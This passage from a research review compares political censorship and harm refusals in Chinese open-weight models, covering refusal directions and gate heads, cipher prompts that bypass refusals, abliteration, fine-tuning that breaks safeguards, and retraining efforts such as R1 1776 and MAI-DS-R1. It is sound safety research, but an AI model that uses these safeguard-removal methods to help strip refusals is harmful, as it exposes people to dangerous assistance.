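Refusals first rose and then fell across the three generations, and steering was already high in the oldest model, although Frank describes refusal as falling to zero while steering rose to its maximum. The increase in steering is also uncertain, because the same AI judge agreed with a human rater only 54% of the time on a related task with eight categories. Still, looking only for a refusal direction would miss most of the political restriction in the newest models.

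### The components that turn detection into refusal

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank looked for the parts of a model that do the routing, focusing on attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 of these heads. Frank compared pairs of questions, such as what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and what happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989.

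Frank took ten promising heads and swapped each one's activations between the two questions in a pair. If a head's Berlin Wall activations make an ordinary answer to the Tiananmen question more likely, the head was contributing to the restriction. The opposite swap tests whether the head's Tiananmen activations make an ordinary answer to the Berlin Wall question less likely.

The head with the strongest combined effect, which Frank calls a gate, is in layer 17. It attends to the sensitive words in the prompt, just after the detection signal has formed in layers 15 and 16. Other heads, mainly in layers 22 and 23, amplify the push towards refusal. When Frank disabled the gate, five of six later heads contributed less to refusal.

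The gate has a small effect on its own. The two swaps changed the likelihood of the ordinary answer by 1.1% and 0.3% of the original difference between the questions, although these effects were clearly larger than chance. In a small check, disabling the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5%, while disabling random heads at similar depths weakened them by 3.9% on average.

Changing the detection signal itself had a much greater effect on Qwen3-8B's answers. As Frank subtracted more of the political direction, refusals of Tiananmen questions fell from 100% to zero. Adding the direction to questions about other countries made the model start refusing them. At the highest strength, it refused 75% of the questions matched to those about Xinjiang. The political direction can therefore cause refusals even when the question isn't about China.

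Frank also found gates and amplifiers in Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B, but no single head turns refusal on or off in either model. The main tests on these models used harmful requests. In a test scored by people, Phi refused all 33 requests without any intervention, 32 with the gate disabled, and eight with ten heads disabled across several layers. In Gemma, disabling a larger group of heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30.

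Both kinds of refusal also depend on the model recognising the request early. Frank rewrote prompts in a cipher that replaces each letter with another, and gave the models examples of how it worked. The gate's measured influence fell by 70% for political prompts in Qwen and by about 99% for harmful prompts in Phi and Gemma. The models mostly tried to decode the text instead of refusing. When Frank restored the normal activations of Phi's gate, an automated check counted refusals on 58 of 120 encoded prompts, up from none. The same step restored no refusals in Qwen, but Qwen had refused only nine of those prompts in plain text.

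These results support the idea that a model first recognises a topic and then routes it to a response. They don't favour any of the three pictures, because the political evidence comes from Qwen and the harm evidence from Phi and Gemma. Researchers could decide between the pictures by finding both gates in one model and checking whether disabling the amplifiers for political refusals also weakens harm refusals.

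### Political answers without the usual reasoning

Reasoning models offer another way to compare the two restrictions within one model, because they write out their reasoning before they answer. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, studied three Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model. When asked about sensitive topics, these models often closed the reasoning section immediately and went straight to the answer. Cyberey and Evans call this "thought suppression". They compared 1,455 prompts likely to offend the Chinese Communist Party with 513 harmful ones:

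| Model | Prompts | Refused | Skipped reasoning | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Political | 25.0% | 59.8% | 24.8% |
| | Harmful | 6.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 7 billion | Political | 32.4% | 75.3% | 31.5% |
| | Harmful | 23.0% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| 32 billion | Political | 43.6% | 74.8% | 41.6% |
| | Harmful | 25.7% | 2.9% | 2.5% |

In the 7-billion-parameter model, about 97% of political refusals came without any reasoning, compared with 19% of harm refusals. Before refusing a harmful request, the model could write at length about its guidelines and possible misuse.

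This difference is hard to explain with one common mechanism. The model behaves differently between receiving the request and refusing it, which suggests that more than the trigger differs. Of the evidence in this section, this comes closest to supporting two fully separate mechanisms. But the difference could have a simple cause, such as DeepSeek training R1 on political examples without reasoning. The two routes might also end in a shared refusal output.

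When a model skipped its reasoning, it often steered the answer instead of refusing. The 7-billion-parameter model did this on about 44% of the political prompts, and its answers often followed the Chinese government's position. Questions about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests tended to lead to refusals, while questions about Taiwan's sovereignty tended to produce official statements. Harmful prompts occasionally had the same effect. When asked how to use brainwashing to change someone's beliefs, the model skipped its reasoning and praised China's "core socialist values".

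Cyberey and Evans found a direction for thought suppression in the 7-billion-parameter model. When they pushed against it, the model resumed its thinking and could list reasons why Tiananmen is a taboo subject in China. They did not report whether it still refused harmful requests. In eight other models, they used harmful and harmless requests to find a refusal direction. Pushing against it greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests, but they tested it only on general safety and instruction prompts. Neither experiment therefore shows whether someone could remove a model's political restrictions without also removing its harm refusals, or the reverse.

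*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) studied a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had made by retraining Meta's Llama 3.3. Reasoning was missing from 96% of the refusals sampled, but the paper found that skipping it rarely causes a refusal by itself. When forced to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, the model refused only three. It probably recognises a topic first, which leads it both to skip its reasoning and to refuse.

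They mainly wanted to map everything a model refuses, without deciding in advance what to look for. They wrote the start of the model's reply, a claim to remember a list of forbidden topics, and let the model continue the list. They then checked whether the model refused requests about each topic, and used the refused topics to generate more. On Tulu 3, a model whose safety training data is public, the method found 83% of the 36 topics in that data.

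Llama and the DeepSeek version refused many of the same crime-related topics, but only the DeepSeek version refused a long list of topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek's training evidently added political refusals to a model that already refused harmful requests. This is compatible with all three pictures, since a model could put the new topics in its existing category of unwanted requests or handle them separately. Rager and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish refusals a developer trained deliberately from those the model generalised from other examples.

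Rager and colleagues then tested R1-1776, a version of this DeepSeek model that the American company Perplexity had retrained to answer political questions. At full precision, it refused none of the ten groups of political topics they compared. With its weights rounded to 8 bits each, a common way to save memory, it refused all ten. When asked about Tiananmen, the rounded model skipped its reasoning and gave a stock refusal. Rounding adds no information about which topics Beijing considers sensitive, so the retraining must have left the political restriction in the weights and only stopped it from taking effect.

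## What remains after refusal is edited out of the weights

Perplexity retrained a DeepSeek model to answer political questions. Others remove refusals with a simpler method called abliteration. They estimate the direction associated with refusal, remove it from the weights and publish the result, often as an "uncensored" version of the model. Ko points out that someone in Taiwan who installs such a version of a Chinese model might reasonably expect it to describe Taiwan and the 1989 protests without Beijing's framing.

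Abliteration is also useful as an experiment because it removes something from a model without adding data, so it can't teach the model new facts or official phrases. If the edited model still uses Beijing's name for an event, it must have learned that name before the edit.

### A direction found from harmful requests

Abliteration is based on Arditi and colleagues' 2024 finding that removing a single direction largely disables refusal. It makes that change permanent in the weights, using a direction estimated from harmful and harmless requests.

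The estimate used for abliteration includes no political questions. If abliteration stops a model's political refusals as well, the two kinds of refusal must have something in common. One possibility is that the edited model no longer represents any request as harmful. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes this as a reason to test abliterated models on political questions. Another is that the model still represents a topic as sensitive, but this no longer leads to a refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes jailbreaks that have a similar effect on harmful requests.

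Researchers have since found that many directions can control refusal, so the result of abliteration depends on which one an editor removes. Joad and colleagues tested this in three models on the same set of prompts, which the models normally refused. Removing a direction based on general safety prompts ended only 2–14% of the refusals, while removing one based on a mixture of all eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance ended 70–87%. Removing the safety direction also left in place many refusals unrelated to harm, such as refusals of requests too vague to answer. Their study included no political category, but a political refusal could plausibly survive in the same way.

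### Two models before and after the edit

Ko tested abliteration on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, comparing each original with an edited version published by someone else. Ko ran heavily compressed copies of all four models. A check of the files showed that the edited versions differed from the originals only in the parts of the weights their makers reported changing.

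Each model judged 22 pairs of statements: 16 about Taiwan's sovereignty, three about 1989, and three controls about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. In each sovereignty pair, one statement fits the position of Taiwan, officially the Republic of China, and the other gives Beijing's position. The 1989 pairs set the documented record against Beijing's account. Every statement appeared in Traditional Chinese, Simplified Chinese and English, and the two Chinese versions differed only in their characters. The score for a pair is:

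score = P("yes" to Taiwan's side or the documented record) − P("yes" to Beijing's side)

A score of +1 means that the model always accepts the first statement and rejects the second, −1 means the reverse, and 0 means that it favours neither. Subtracting the two probabilities largely cancels out a general tendency to say "yes". The table gives the average scores:

| Model | Topic | Traditional | Simplified | English |
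|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | Sovereignty | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, edited | Sovereignty | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| NVIDIA, original | Sovereignty | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| NVIDIA, edited | Sovereignty | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | 1989 | +0.09 | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| Qwen, edited | 1989 | +0.52 | +0.42 | +0.67 |
| NVIDIA, original | 1989 | +0.34 | +0.20 | +0.43 |
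| NVIDIA, edited | 1989 | +0.43 | +0.30 | +0.49 |

Ko also collected 972 open answers by asking each of the four models 27 questions, three times in each script. The original Qwen gave 27 answers about 1989, and 23 of them were refusals. The other four answers gave the official narrative, so none of the 27 mentioned that the army had fired on civilians. The edited version did not refuse any of the questions about 1989.

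The edit also changed which statements Qwen accepted. In Traditional Chinese, the original model was about equally likely to agree that the army had fired on civilians (0.57) and that it had not (0.58). The edited version clearly favoured the true statement in all three scripts. Its sovereignty scores rose by between 0.21 and 0.34 (calculated before rounding).

The edited Qwen still agreed that "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China", with a probability of 0.77 in Traditional Chinese, 0.98 in Simplified Chinese and 0.80 in English. In Simplified Chinese, it agreed that the 1989 protests were a "counter-revolutionary riot" with a probability of 0.60, and also that they were a peaceful pro-democracy movement with a probability of 0.67. It kept using Beijing's official names for the events without attributing them to Beijing.

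Abliteration had much less effect on NVIDIA's model, which had refused only once in 243 answers. Its sovereignty scores changed by at most 0.06 and its 1989 scores by at most 0.10. The edit mostly made it more likely to answer "yes" to either side's claim. In Traditional Chinese, the probability that it called Taiwan a country rose from 0.22 to 0.51, and on one wording the probability that it called Taiwan part of the People's Republic rose from 0.42 to 0.60.

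A single yes-or-no question can't distinguish a model that has become more agreeable from one that has changed its position. In Ko's small pilot, the edited NVIDIA model switched to "yes" when asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, which nearly misled Ko into thinking that abliteration had exposed a hidden pro-Beijing leaning. The full experiment showed that the original model had been close to undecided on that wording, and that the edit had pushed it to "yes" by making it more agreeable in general.

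The script of the question affected the scores much more than the edit did. The original NVIDIA model scored 0.06 in Traditional characters and 0.91 in Simplified ones on whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. This was an extreme case, but the model's average sovereignty score also differed between the two scripts, by 0.53 before the edit and 0.51 after it. All four models scored at least 0.92 on the control statements in every script, so they are not simply worse at reading Simplified Chinese.

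### Learned phrases and positions

Some of Qwen's official messaging did disappear with its refusals. The original model called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China", or something very similar, in 166 of its 243 open answers, nearly always near the beginning. The edited version did so in 115, 85 of them near the beginning. When asked questions in Traditional Chinese, the original answered about half of them in Simplified characters, and the edited version about 15%.

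Ko suggests that Alibaba trained these habits together with the refusals, so an edit that targeted refusal weakened them too. What survived would then have another source, perhaps the large amount of Chinese web text that uses Beijing's terms. This is plausible, but Ko did not have access to either model's training data.

Further experiments on the edited NVIDIA model suggest that its framing is harder to edit than refusal. Ko computed a direction for the difference between Traditional and Simplified Chinese statements about Taiwan, then added it to the activations. At strengths that left the model working normally, this changed the gap between the scripts by at most 0.02. A direction for Taiwan's position raised scores on eight new pairs by only 0.04 to 0.06, and reversing it lowered them by 0.07 to 0.11. These results fit Ko's view that the model learned the framing from many passages of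 text, although a better method might find a direction that controls it.

A model can also depart from its usual position without a change to its weights. Ko told the edited Qwen, in four sentences of instructions, that it was assisting a user in Taiwan and that Taiwan is a sovereign state. Its sovereignty scores rose to between 0.93 and 0.97, and the gap between scripts almost vanished. The instructions partly supplied the answers, so this shows how readily the model follows its context, not what knowledge is stored in its weights. Ko expects that opposite instructions would work just as well, but did not test any.

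### The reference point behind the scores

Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature, and the scores depend on the contested political judgement that the Republic of China is a sovereign state and not part of the People's Republic. Ko says openly that this is a personal position, and argues that the constitution of the Republic of China is the best available reference for factual questions about Taiwan. Governments from both of Taiwan's major parties have operated under it. Ko accepts that the constitution isn't neutral, but holds that no reference would be.

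Four of the 16 sovereignty pairs are also about more than facts. One is about whether Taiwan could defend itself against an attack, and another is about who should decide its future. A model could score below +1 on these because it is uncertain or takes a different view on a question that people in Taiwan also debate.

The wording of the statements also affected the scores. Most of the statements came from an existing benchmark and called the state simply "Taiwan". When Ko changed this to "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", every model's average score rose, by 0.10 to 0.33. The new wording weakened the edited Qwen's pro-Beijing position but did not remove it. The model now agreed with Beijing's claim to Taiwan only in Simplified Chinese (0.80, compared with 0.33 in Traditional Chinese and 0.09 in English), but it still almost never accepted that the Republic of China (Taiwan) is a sovereign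 state.

Ko also criticises the benchmark's scoring rules, which Ko's earlier benchmark shares. These rules fail an answer that contains certain phrases unless it also contains an expression from a fixed list, such as "Beijing claims". They therefore fail some answers that attribute the claim to Beijing in other words, and some that deny it. They failed 89 of the original NVIDIA model's answers, but 64 of those did not assert Beijing's position.

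The contested reference point affects how far from "correct" a model appears, but it does not undermine the comparison before and after abliteration, because both versions of a model judged the same statements. Abliteration changed Qwen much more than the NVIDIA model under either wording. With the new wording, it raised Qwen's average scores by 0.36 to 0.37 and the NVIDIA model's by 0.03 to 0.07.

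### Why another Qwen model kept refusing

Frank's experiment on Qwen3-8B seems to contradict Ko's result. After Frank removed a harm direction, the model still refused 35% of political questions, whereas Ko found no refusals. Ko counted refusals by searching for typical phrases near the start of each answer. This method would miss some evasive replies, but that is unlikely to explain the difference.

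The two Qwen models come from different generations, and Alibaba may have trained them differently. Size is a less convincing explanation. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that small models represent all kinds of refusal similarly, while large ones represent each kind differently. If so, removing a harm direction from a model as small as Qwen3-8B should have been especially effective against its political refusals.

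A poorly estimated direction is a more likely explanation. Frank seems to have used a harm direction based on only eight pairs of prompts here, a number that Frank's paper calls unreliable. The cosine similarity between the directions from eight pairs and from 120 pairs was only 0.19–0.44, so fully removing the eight-pair direction would leave 90–98% of the 120-pair direction's length. Joad and colleagues' results also show that removing a direction based on a narrow set of prompts can leave most refusals in place.

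Frank also intervened at one layer at a time, whereas the edit to Ko's Qwen extends through the whole model. In Frank's other experiments on Qwen3-8B, attention heads in several later layers contributed to refusal, so they might restore what an edit at a single layer removes. The strength of the intervention could matter too, since Frank tested a range of strengths and the weaker ones may have produced many of the remaining refusals.

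Another explanation is that Frank and the maker of the edited Qwen removed different things. A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests can represent mostly harmfulness or mostly refusal, depending on where in the prompt a researcher records the activations. If political and harm triggers are separate but lead to the same refusal output, removing harmfulness should leave many political refusals, as in Frank's test, while removing the refusal output should end them all, as in Ko's. Both results could then be correct, even for the same model.

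García-Ferrero and colleagues' selective edit of the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model also supports separate triggers, since it would not be possible if political and harm-based refusals shared a single mechanism. But if abliteration with a harm-based direction ends political refusals, the two mechanisms can't be fully separate. Of the three explanations, only separate triggers with a shared refusal output predicts both results.

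This argument combines results from different models, which may work differently. Ko also could not check how the maker of the edited Qwen had calculated the new weights. If that calculation used political questions, the loss of political refusals is little evidence that they share anything with harm refusals. A stronger test would use one model and a direction known to be calculated only from harmful and harmless requests, and would count both kinds of refusal before and after the edit.

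### Side effects on decisions with nothing to refuse

Comparisons like Ko's are easiest to interpret if abliteration changes only refusal. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this with a task that gives a model no reason to refuse. Google's Gemma-4-26B, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B and an abliterated version of each predicted whether each of 60 Polish shares would rise or fall in a given week. Each model made five predictions per share per week for 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 across the four models. The original models never refused.

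The edited models predicted rises more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Each pair of models saw identical information, so the rising market can't explain the difference. The edited models were also more optimistic in the weeks when the market fell.

Each model also had to write a sentence arguing against its own decision. In these sentences, the edited models used fewer words expressing doubt (for Qwen, 1.3 per hundred words, down from 3.5) and more words such as "although". Stated confidence rose by 0.109 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1 and fell by only 0.008 for Gemma. Fafuła registered predictions about optimism, low confidence and expressions of doubt in advance, but only the one about optimism held up as planned. The findings on language and confidence are more tentative because the low-confidence prediction failed and Fafuła fixed the list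 of doubt words only after the run.

The edited models were no better at predicting prices. Damage to their general abilities is also an unlikely explanation, at least for Qwen, whose edited version followed the instructions as well as the original did.

Fafuła notes that the optimism might be part of a broader shift towards positive or agreeable answers. Such a shift would fit Ko's finding that the edited NVIDIA model said "yes" more often, but it would not explain why Ko's Qwen agreed with Beijing's statements less often after the edit.

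It is less clear whether removing refusal itself caused these effects. Fafuła did not compare abliteration with an equally large edit along an unrelated direction, which might also have made the models more optimistic. Both edited models came from the same maker, who has not fully published the method. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* describes how such makers sometimes retrain a model lightly to repair damage, which, unlike abliteration itself, adds data.

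The files that come with an edited model can distort a comparison. The edited Gemma included an outdated template for formatting prompts, which garbled its instructions. Fafuła noticed this only by checking the formatted text, then discarded the results and reran the test. Ko's edited models had the same templates as their originals, so this error can't explain Ko's results.

### Why "uncensored" is the wrong word

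A user who downloads an abliterated model to ask about Tiananmen also gets a model with little or no protection against harmful requests. In a quick check with six sensitive prompts, Fafuła's original models refused nearly every time, while the abliterated ones refused at most 17% of the time. Ko did not test harmful requests but warns that abliterated models answer them and should not be deployed without other safeguards.

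A model that no longer refuses may still give users Beijing's account of the 1989 protests. Ko's edited Qwen answered every question about 1989, but it sometimes described the protests in official terms without attributing them to the government. Some readers might trust such an answer more than a refusal, which at least shows that the model is withholding something.

Abliteration may also have less political benefit in newer models. Frank's two Qwen3.5 models, for example, steered their political answers instead of refusing. Removing refusal from such a model would still make it more dangerous, but users could expect at most a partial change in political framing, like the one in Ko's Qwen.

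The label is also misleading for NVIDIA's model, which hardly ever refused political questions even before abliteration. No Chinese regulator required the model's slant in Simplified Chinese. Abliteration left this slant almost unchanged, so a user who wrote in Simplified characters would still get answers much closer to Beijing's position than one who wrote in Traditional characters.

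## Retraining that removes one restriction and keeps the other

Unlike abliteration, retraining gives a model new examples to learn from, so a company can replace a refusal about Tiananmen with an answer and add harm refusals at the same time. Retraining is therefore useful for learning what someone can build from a Chinese model, but less useful for learning how the original model stored its restrictions. Even a model that used the same mechanism for both kinds of refusal might learn to treat politics and harm differently, given enough new examples.

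Since early 2025, several companies have retrained or edited Chinese models to make them answer political questions. They mostly tested their own products, and their main results usually cover only politics.

### R1 1776

In February 2025, the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity collected 40,000 multilingual user prompts that had triggered censored answers. Perplexity said finding accurate, well-reasoned answers to these prompts was one of its biggest challenges, but did not disclose exactly where the answers came from.

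Perplexity's model page, *R1 1776*, describes a test with more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges estimated how likely the model was to evade a question or give an "overly sanitized" answer, so the test should catch some steering as well as refusals. Perplexity concluded that the model now covers the censored topics fully and without bias, and that its maths and reasoning are as good as before. Neither result shows whether the model still refuses to help with weapons or fraud.

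Outside tests are less favourable. Rager and colleagues found that political refusals returned in their 8-bit version of R1 1776. Microsoft, which made a competing version of DeepSeek-R1, found that R1 1776 had become significantly worse at a set of maths problems in Chinese. Perplexity could have missed this if it tested maths mainly in English.

### MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft released its version, MAI-DS-R1, in April 2025. It is the most relevant case because Microsoft wanted the model both to answer political questions and to produce less harmful content. According to the model page, *MAI-DS-R1*, the training data included 110,000 examples from the public Tulu 3 collection, covering safety and other requests a model should decline. Microsoft added about 350,000 multilingual examples of its own on "various topics with reported biases".

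Microsoft used DeepSeek-R1 to write the reasoning and answers for both sets. R1 blocked many of these topics, so Microsoft must have found a way to get usable answers, perhaps by giving it source material or discarding the refusals. If R1 could write the answers without source material, it already contained much of the information and mainly had to be trained to use it.

Microsoft tested the original R1, R1 1776 and its own model:

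| | Political test | Harm test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 3,300 on topics that R1 blocked, in 11 languages | 320 from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests |
| Measures | Share of blocked prompts now answered, and relevance of the answers on a scale from 0 to 4 | Share of requests that produced the harmful content |
| Result for MAI-DS-R1 | Answered 99.3%, the same as R1 1776, with more relevant answers | Less harmful content than either R1 or R1 1776 |

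(The model page says that MAI-DS-R1 "blocked" 99.3% of the samples, but the context makes clear that it answered them.)

These results show that one round of training can make a model both more open about politics and stricter about harm. R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 answered the same share of blocked prompts but differed on harm, so a model's political openness does not determine how strict it is about harm.

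It is less clear whether MAI-DS-R1 kept the harm refusals it started with. Microsoft added many safety examples, which could have replaced refusals that the political training weakened. To find out, Microsoft would have had to train another copy of R1 on the political examples alone. R1 1776 is only a rough substitute for that copy, because Perplexity used different prompts and answers. Microsoft's summary also ranks R1 1776 only against MAI-DS-R1, so it doesn't show whether Perplexity's training made R1 more harmful.

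DeepSeek's models also started with weak harm restrictions, as CAISI's jailbreak tests showed. Because such a model has few robust harm refusals to lose, its refusals are easier to improve than those of a model that already refuses reliably.

Microsoft's relevance score measures whether an answer addresses the question, which an answer can do while repeating Beijing's account. A model that had switched entirely from refusal to steering could therefore do well on both political measures.

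The descriptions of the training data leave some doubt about how much of it was political. *MAI DS R1*, a listing on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, describes the 350,000 examples as "safety-alignment samples". Microsoft's summary of the training data, *MAI-DS-R1-FP8*, describes the two sets together as intended to reduce bias and improve protection against harm across languages and sensitive topics. If the larger set also included harmful requests, the balance between the two kinds of training would differ from what the totals suggest.

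Independent testing has become harder since then. OpenRouter notes that no provider on its service has offered MAI-DS-R1 since 12 December 2025. A researcher would need to run all 671 billion parameters, which take up about 1.3 terabytes at the published precision. Microsoft's 8-bit (FP8) version needs about half as much memory. MAI-DS-R1 would be a good model for repeating Rager and colleagues' test.

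### Why harm refusals might not survive

Retraining can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when nobody intends it to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues retrained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 chat models. Retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and broke its safeguards. Retraining on ordinary, harmless data also made the models comply with harmful requests more often, although the effect was smaller.

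Removing political restrictions could be more likely to weaken a model's harm avoidance than ordinary retraining. Perplexity's data paired prompts that had triggered censored answers with full answers. A model could learn from this that Chinese politics is an acceptable topic, or it could learn more broadly to stop refusing. López-Ávila and colleagues saw a similar effect in the other direction, when training Qwen3-8B on political refusals made it stricter about other harms.

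Their remedy was to add harmless requests that resembled the forbidden ones. Someone who wants to remove a political restriction could do the reverse by adding harmful requests that the model should still refuse. Microsoft's Tulu examples may have worked this way.

Qi and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, so their results don't establish how much harm protection a current model would lose. The risk also depends on the data and on how much the training changes the weights. A developer therefore can't assume that a model still refuses harmful requests just because the new training examples were harmless.

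### Three tests of the same Qwen model

In autumn 2026, Interpretic AI, the AI company Nous Research and a hobbyist each released an altered version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article by a community news project, describes Interpretic AI's method and results. Nous Research retrained the model to "reinforce Western values" and called the result Arete-27B, according to the company's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026). The hobbyist's version, described in *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA*, is an adapter, a small set of additional weights that a user loads together with the original model.

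| | Questions | What counted as a failure | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic | 113, asked in Chinese | An AI judge called the answer censored | 86.7% | 3.5% |
| Nous Research | 803, drawn from English-language sources | The answer adopted the Chinese state's account | 22% | 0.9% |
| BigBubba | 18 | No required fact, or a whitewashing phrase | 8 of 18 | 6 of 18 |

The original model's failure rate was about four times as high in Interpretic's test as in Nous Research's. Interpretic used the politically sensitive questions from Pan and Xu's set and counted censored answers. Nous Research asked about a wider range of subjects, such as education and the environment, and its propaganda score doesn't count a plain refusal as a failure. Language probably mattered too, because SpeechMap, a public research project cited in the article on Interpretic's test, found that the previous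 generation of Qwen models was most thoroughly censored in Chinese. The percentages therefore don't show which company removed more of the restriction.

Interpretic published much less about its method than the other two. It describes a "targeted weight edit" but provides no paper or code, so its method may be closer to abliteration than to retraining. It does not identify the AI judge or say whether people checked any of the judge's decisions. The change from 98 censored answers to four is too large for a few judging errors to explain. But Interpretic warns that a substantive answer may still be wrong, and it tested political questions only in Chinese.

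Nous Research checked the accuracy of the model's answers as well as whether it answered. For each prompt, it took two to four required facts from a dated source and had another model, Grok 4.7, judge whether the answer stated, missed or contradicted each one. The judge also had to quote a phrase before it could label an answer as propaganda. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average fact score rose from 2.32 to 2.98. Arete therefore states more of the facts, as well as using fewer official phrases, though it still misses many facts. Google's Gemma 4 31B, a model of similar size from outside China, scored 2.58.

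This is the best evidence among the three that retraining can reduce steering as well as refusal, because a model that repeated the official account could not get a low propaganda score. Nous Research also published its training data and all 803 prompts, so others can repeat the work. However, the test measures only the Chinese state's framing, so Arete's score can't establish that its answers are neutral. For example, one of the seven categories is "state versus free market", and a model that gave a one-sided case for free markets would lose no points for propaganda.

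Neither company reports harm refusals in its main results. The hobbyist's test includes two harm checks, and the model passed both before and after the change. Two checks are far too few to rule out a drop in harm refusals. If the adapter had cut the refusal rate to 70%, the model would still have passed both about half the time.

The hobbyist also used the same data to train an adapter on the older Qwen3.6, which then passed all 18 political items. The adapter trained on Qwen3.8 did no better on that model than one taken from Qwen3.6. Retraining that works on one generation may therefore have little effect on the next, although Nous Research's results show that other data and methods can change Qwen3.8 considerably.

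### Code for different clients

Hirundo, a company that sells modifications of open-weight models, has tested whether political training affects a nonpolitical task. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes its work on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct. Hirundo repeatedly asked the model to write the same web service, changing only the named client. Users of the service could register, log in and store private text.

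Hirundo then attacked the finished apps with ready-made exploits. At least one attack succeeded against 70% of the apps for a US defence contractor, compared with 59% of those for a Chinese defence contractor. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private text, compared with about a third of those for a neutral client. Adding a security instruction did not help the US contractor. With the instruction, 74% of its apps were vulnerable, compared with 59% of the neutral client's.

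Hirundo retrained the model with "behavioral unlearning", training meant to make it forget one behaviour while keeping its other abilities. On Hirundo's own 500-question benchmark, the share of answers containing censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. The three security gaps were no longer statistically significant. On ten other programming tasks, the share of working apps stayed about the same.

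Luria concludes that the vulnerability is in the weights and that removing the political alignment also removes the vulnerability. The first conclusion is reasonable because Hirundo ran the model itself, so no service filter could have changed the code. The second needs more evidence, because retraining changes many things in a model, and the gaps might also have shrunk after equally heavy training on something unrelated to politics.

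The estimates of these gaps are not very precise. Hirundo built 190 apps for each contractor, so the difference between 70% and 59% is a little more than twice its standard error. With this sample size, a remaining gap of several percentage points would not be statistically significant. Luria's statement that all three gaps "disappeared" is therefore too strong.

The experiment also covers only one model and one main task, which Hirundo chose from 11 because it had the clearest gap. A gap chosen for its size will often be smaller in a wider test. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* points out that the US and Hong Kong clients were deliberately extreme cases. Hirundo also acknowledges that it can't tell whether anyone created the gap on purpose. In another comparison, the retrained model still wrote significantly less secure code for the US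 contractor than for the neutral client. Hirundo attributes this to the type of organisation rather than its country.

Luria cites similar results from other companies. CrowdStrike, for example, found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when a request mentioned Tibet, compared with 19% otherwise. If such effects are real, a political reference in a request can make a model less careful in ordinary work, and an audit of refusals wouldn't detect this. But writing secure code is a different kind of harm avoidance from refusing to help build a bomb, so Hirundo's results on code can't show whether the retrained model still refuses dangerous requests.

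### Decision models tested on both

Hirundo came closer to testing both restrictions with decision models, which judge whether another AI system should answer a request or take an action. Leybovich (2026) reports in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* that Hirundo added a small update to 17 such models, all based on Qwen. Hirundo used 496 pairs of requests, one about China and one about a comparable event, person or group elsewhere.

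Before the update, Perplexity's main decision model rated the China-related requests 16 points more worthy of restriction on a 100-point scale, and afterwards it rated them 4.8 points more worthy. The gap shrank by 46–82% in 16 of the 17 models, and the other had almost no bias to begin with. Leybovich also reports that the models still blocked harmful requests, and that no model's rate of wrongly blocking safe requests rose by more than two percentage points.

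The matched pairs are stronger evidence of this than a fall in the number of blocked political requests. An update that made a model more permissive overall would lower its ratings for both requests in a pair and could leave the gap between them unchanged. On one model, the number of pairs in which only the request about another country was blocked rose from 6 to 30. Across the models, Hirundo found that the original had blocked both requests in 298 of the 303 new cases of this kind, so the update had usually unblocked the request about China without making the model stricter about the other one.

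These results support the idea that developers can reduce a political restriction without losing protection against harm. However, they come from the company that makes the update, and they involve a decision model, which gives a rating instead of writing an answer and so can't deflect or describe 1989 in official terms. A chat model retrained in the same way might lose its political refusals but still steer its answers, or it might also lose some of its harm refusals because both kinds of refusal depend on the same output.

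### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would start with a model that reliably enforces both restrictions. DeepSeek-R1 is a poor choice because its harm safeguards were weak. The 80-billion-parameter Qwen model that García-Ferrero and colleagues studied would be more suitable because it refused nearly all of their political and harmful prompts.

Researchers could train three copies of the model. The first would learn only from answers to previously restricted political questions, and the second from those answers plus examples of refusing harmful requests. The third would get an equal amount of training on unrelated material, such as cooking or geography. The third copy is needed because Qi and colleagues showed that retraining on harmless material can by itself weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

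If the first copy became more open about politics and lost no more harm refusals than the third, the political restriction could be removed on its own in that model. A larger loss in the first copy would suggest that the two restrictions overlap, or that the model had learned to refuse less in general. If the second copy kept its harm refusals, a developer could still deal with the overlap by choosing the training data carefully.

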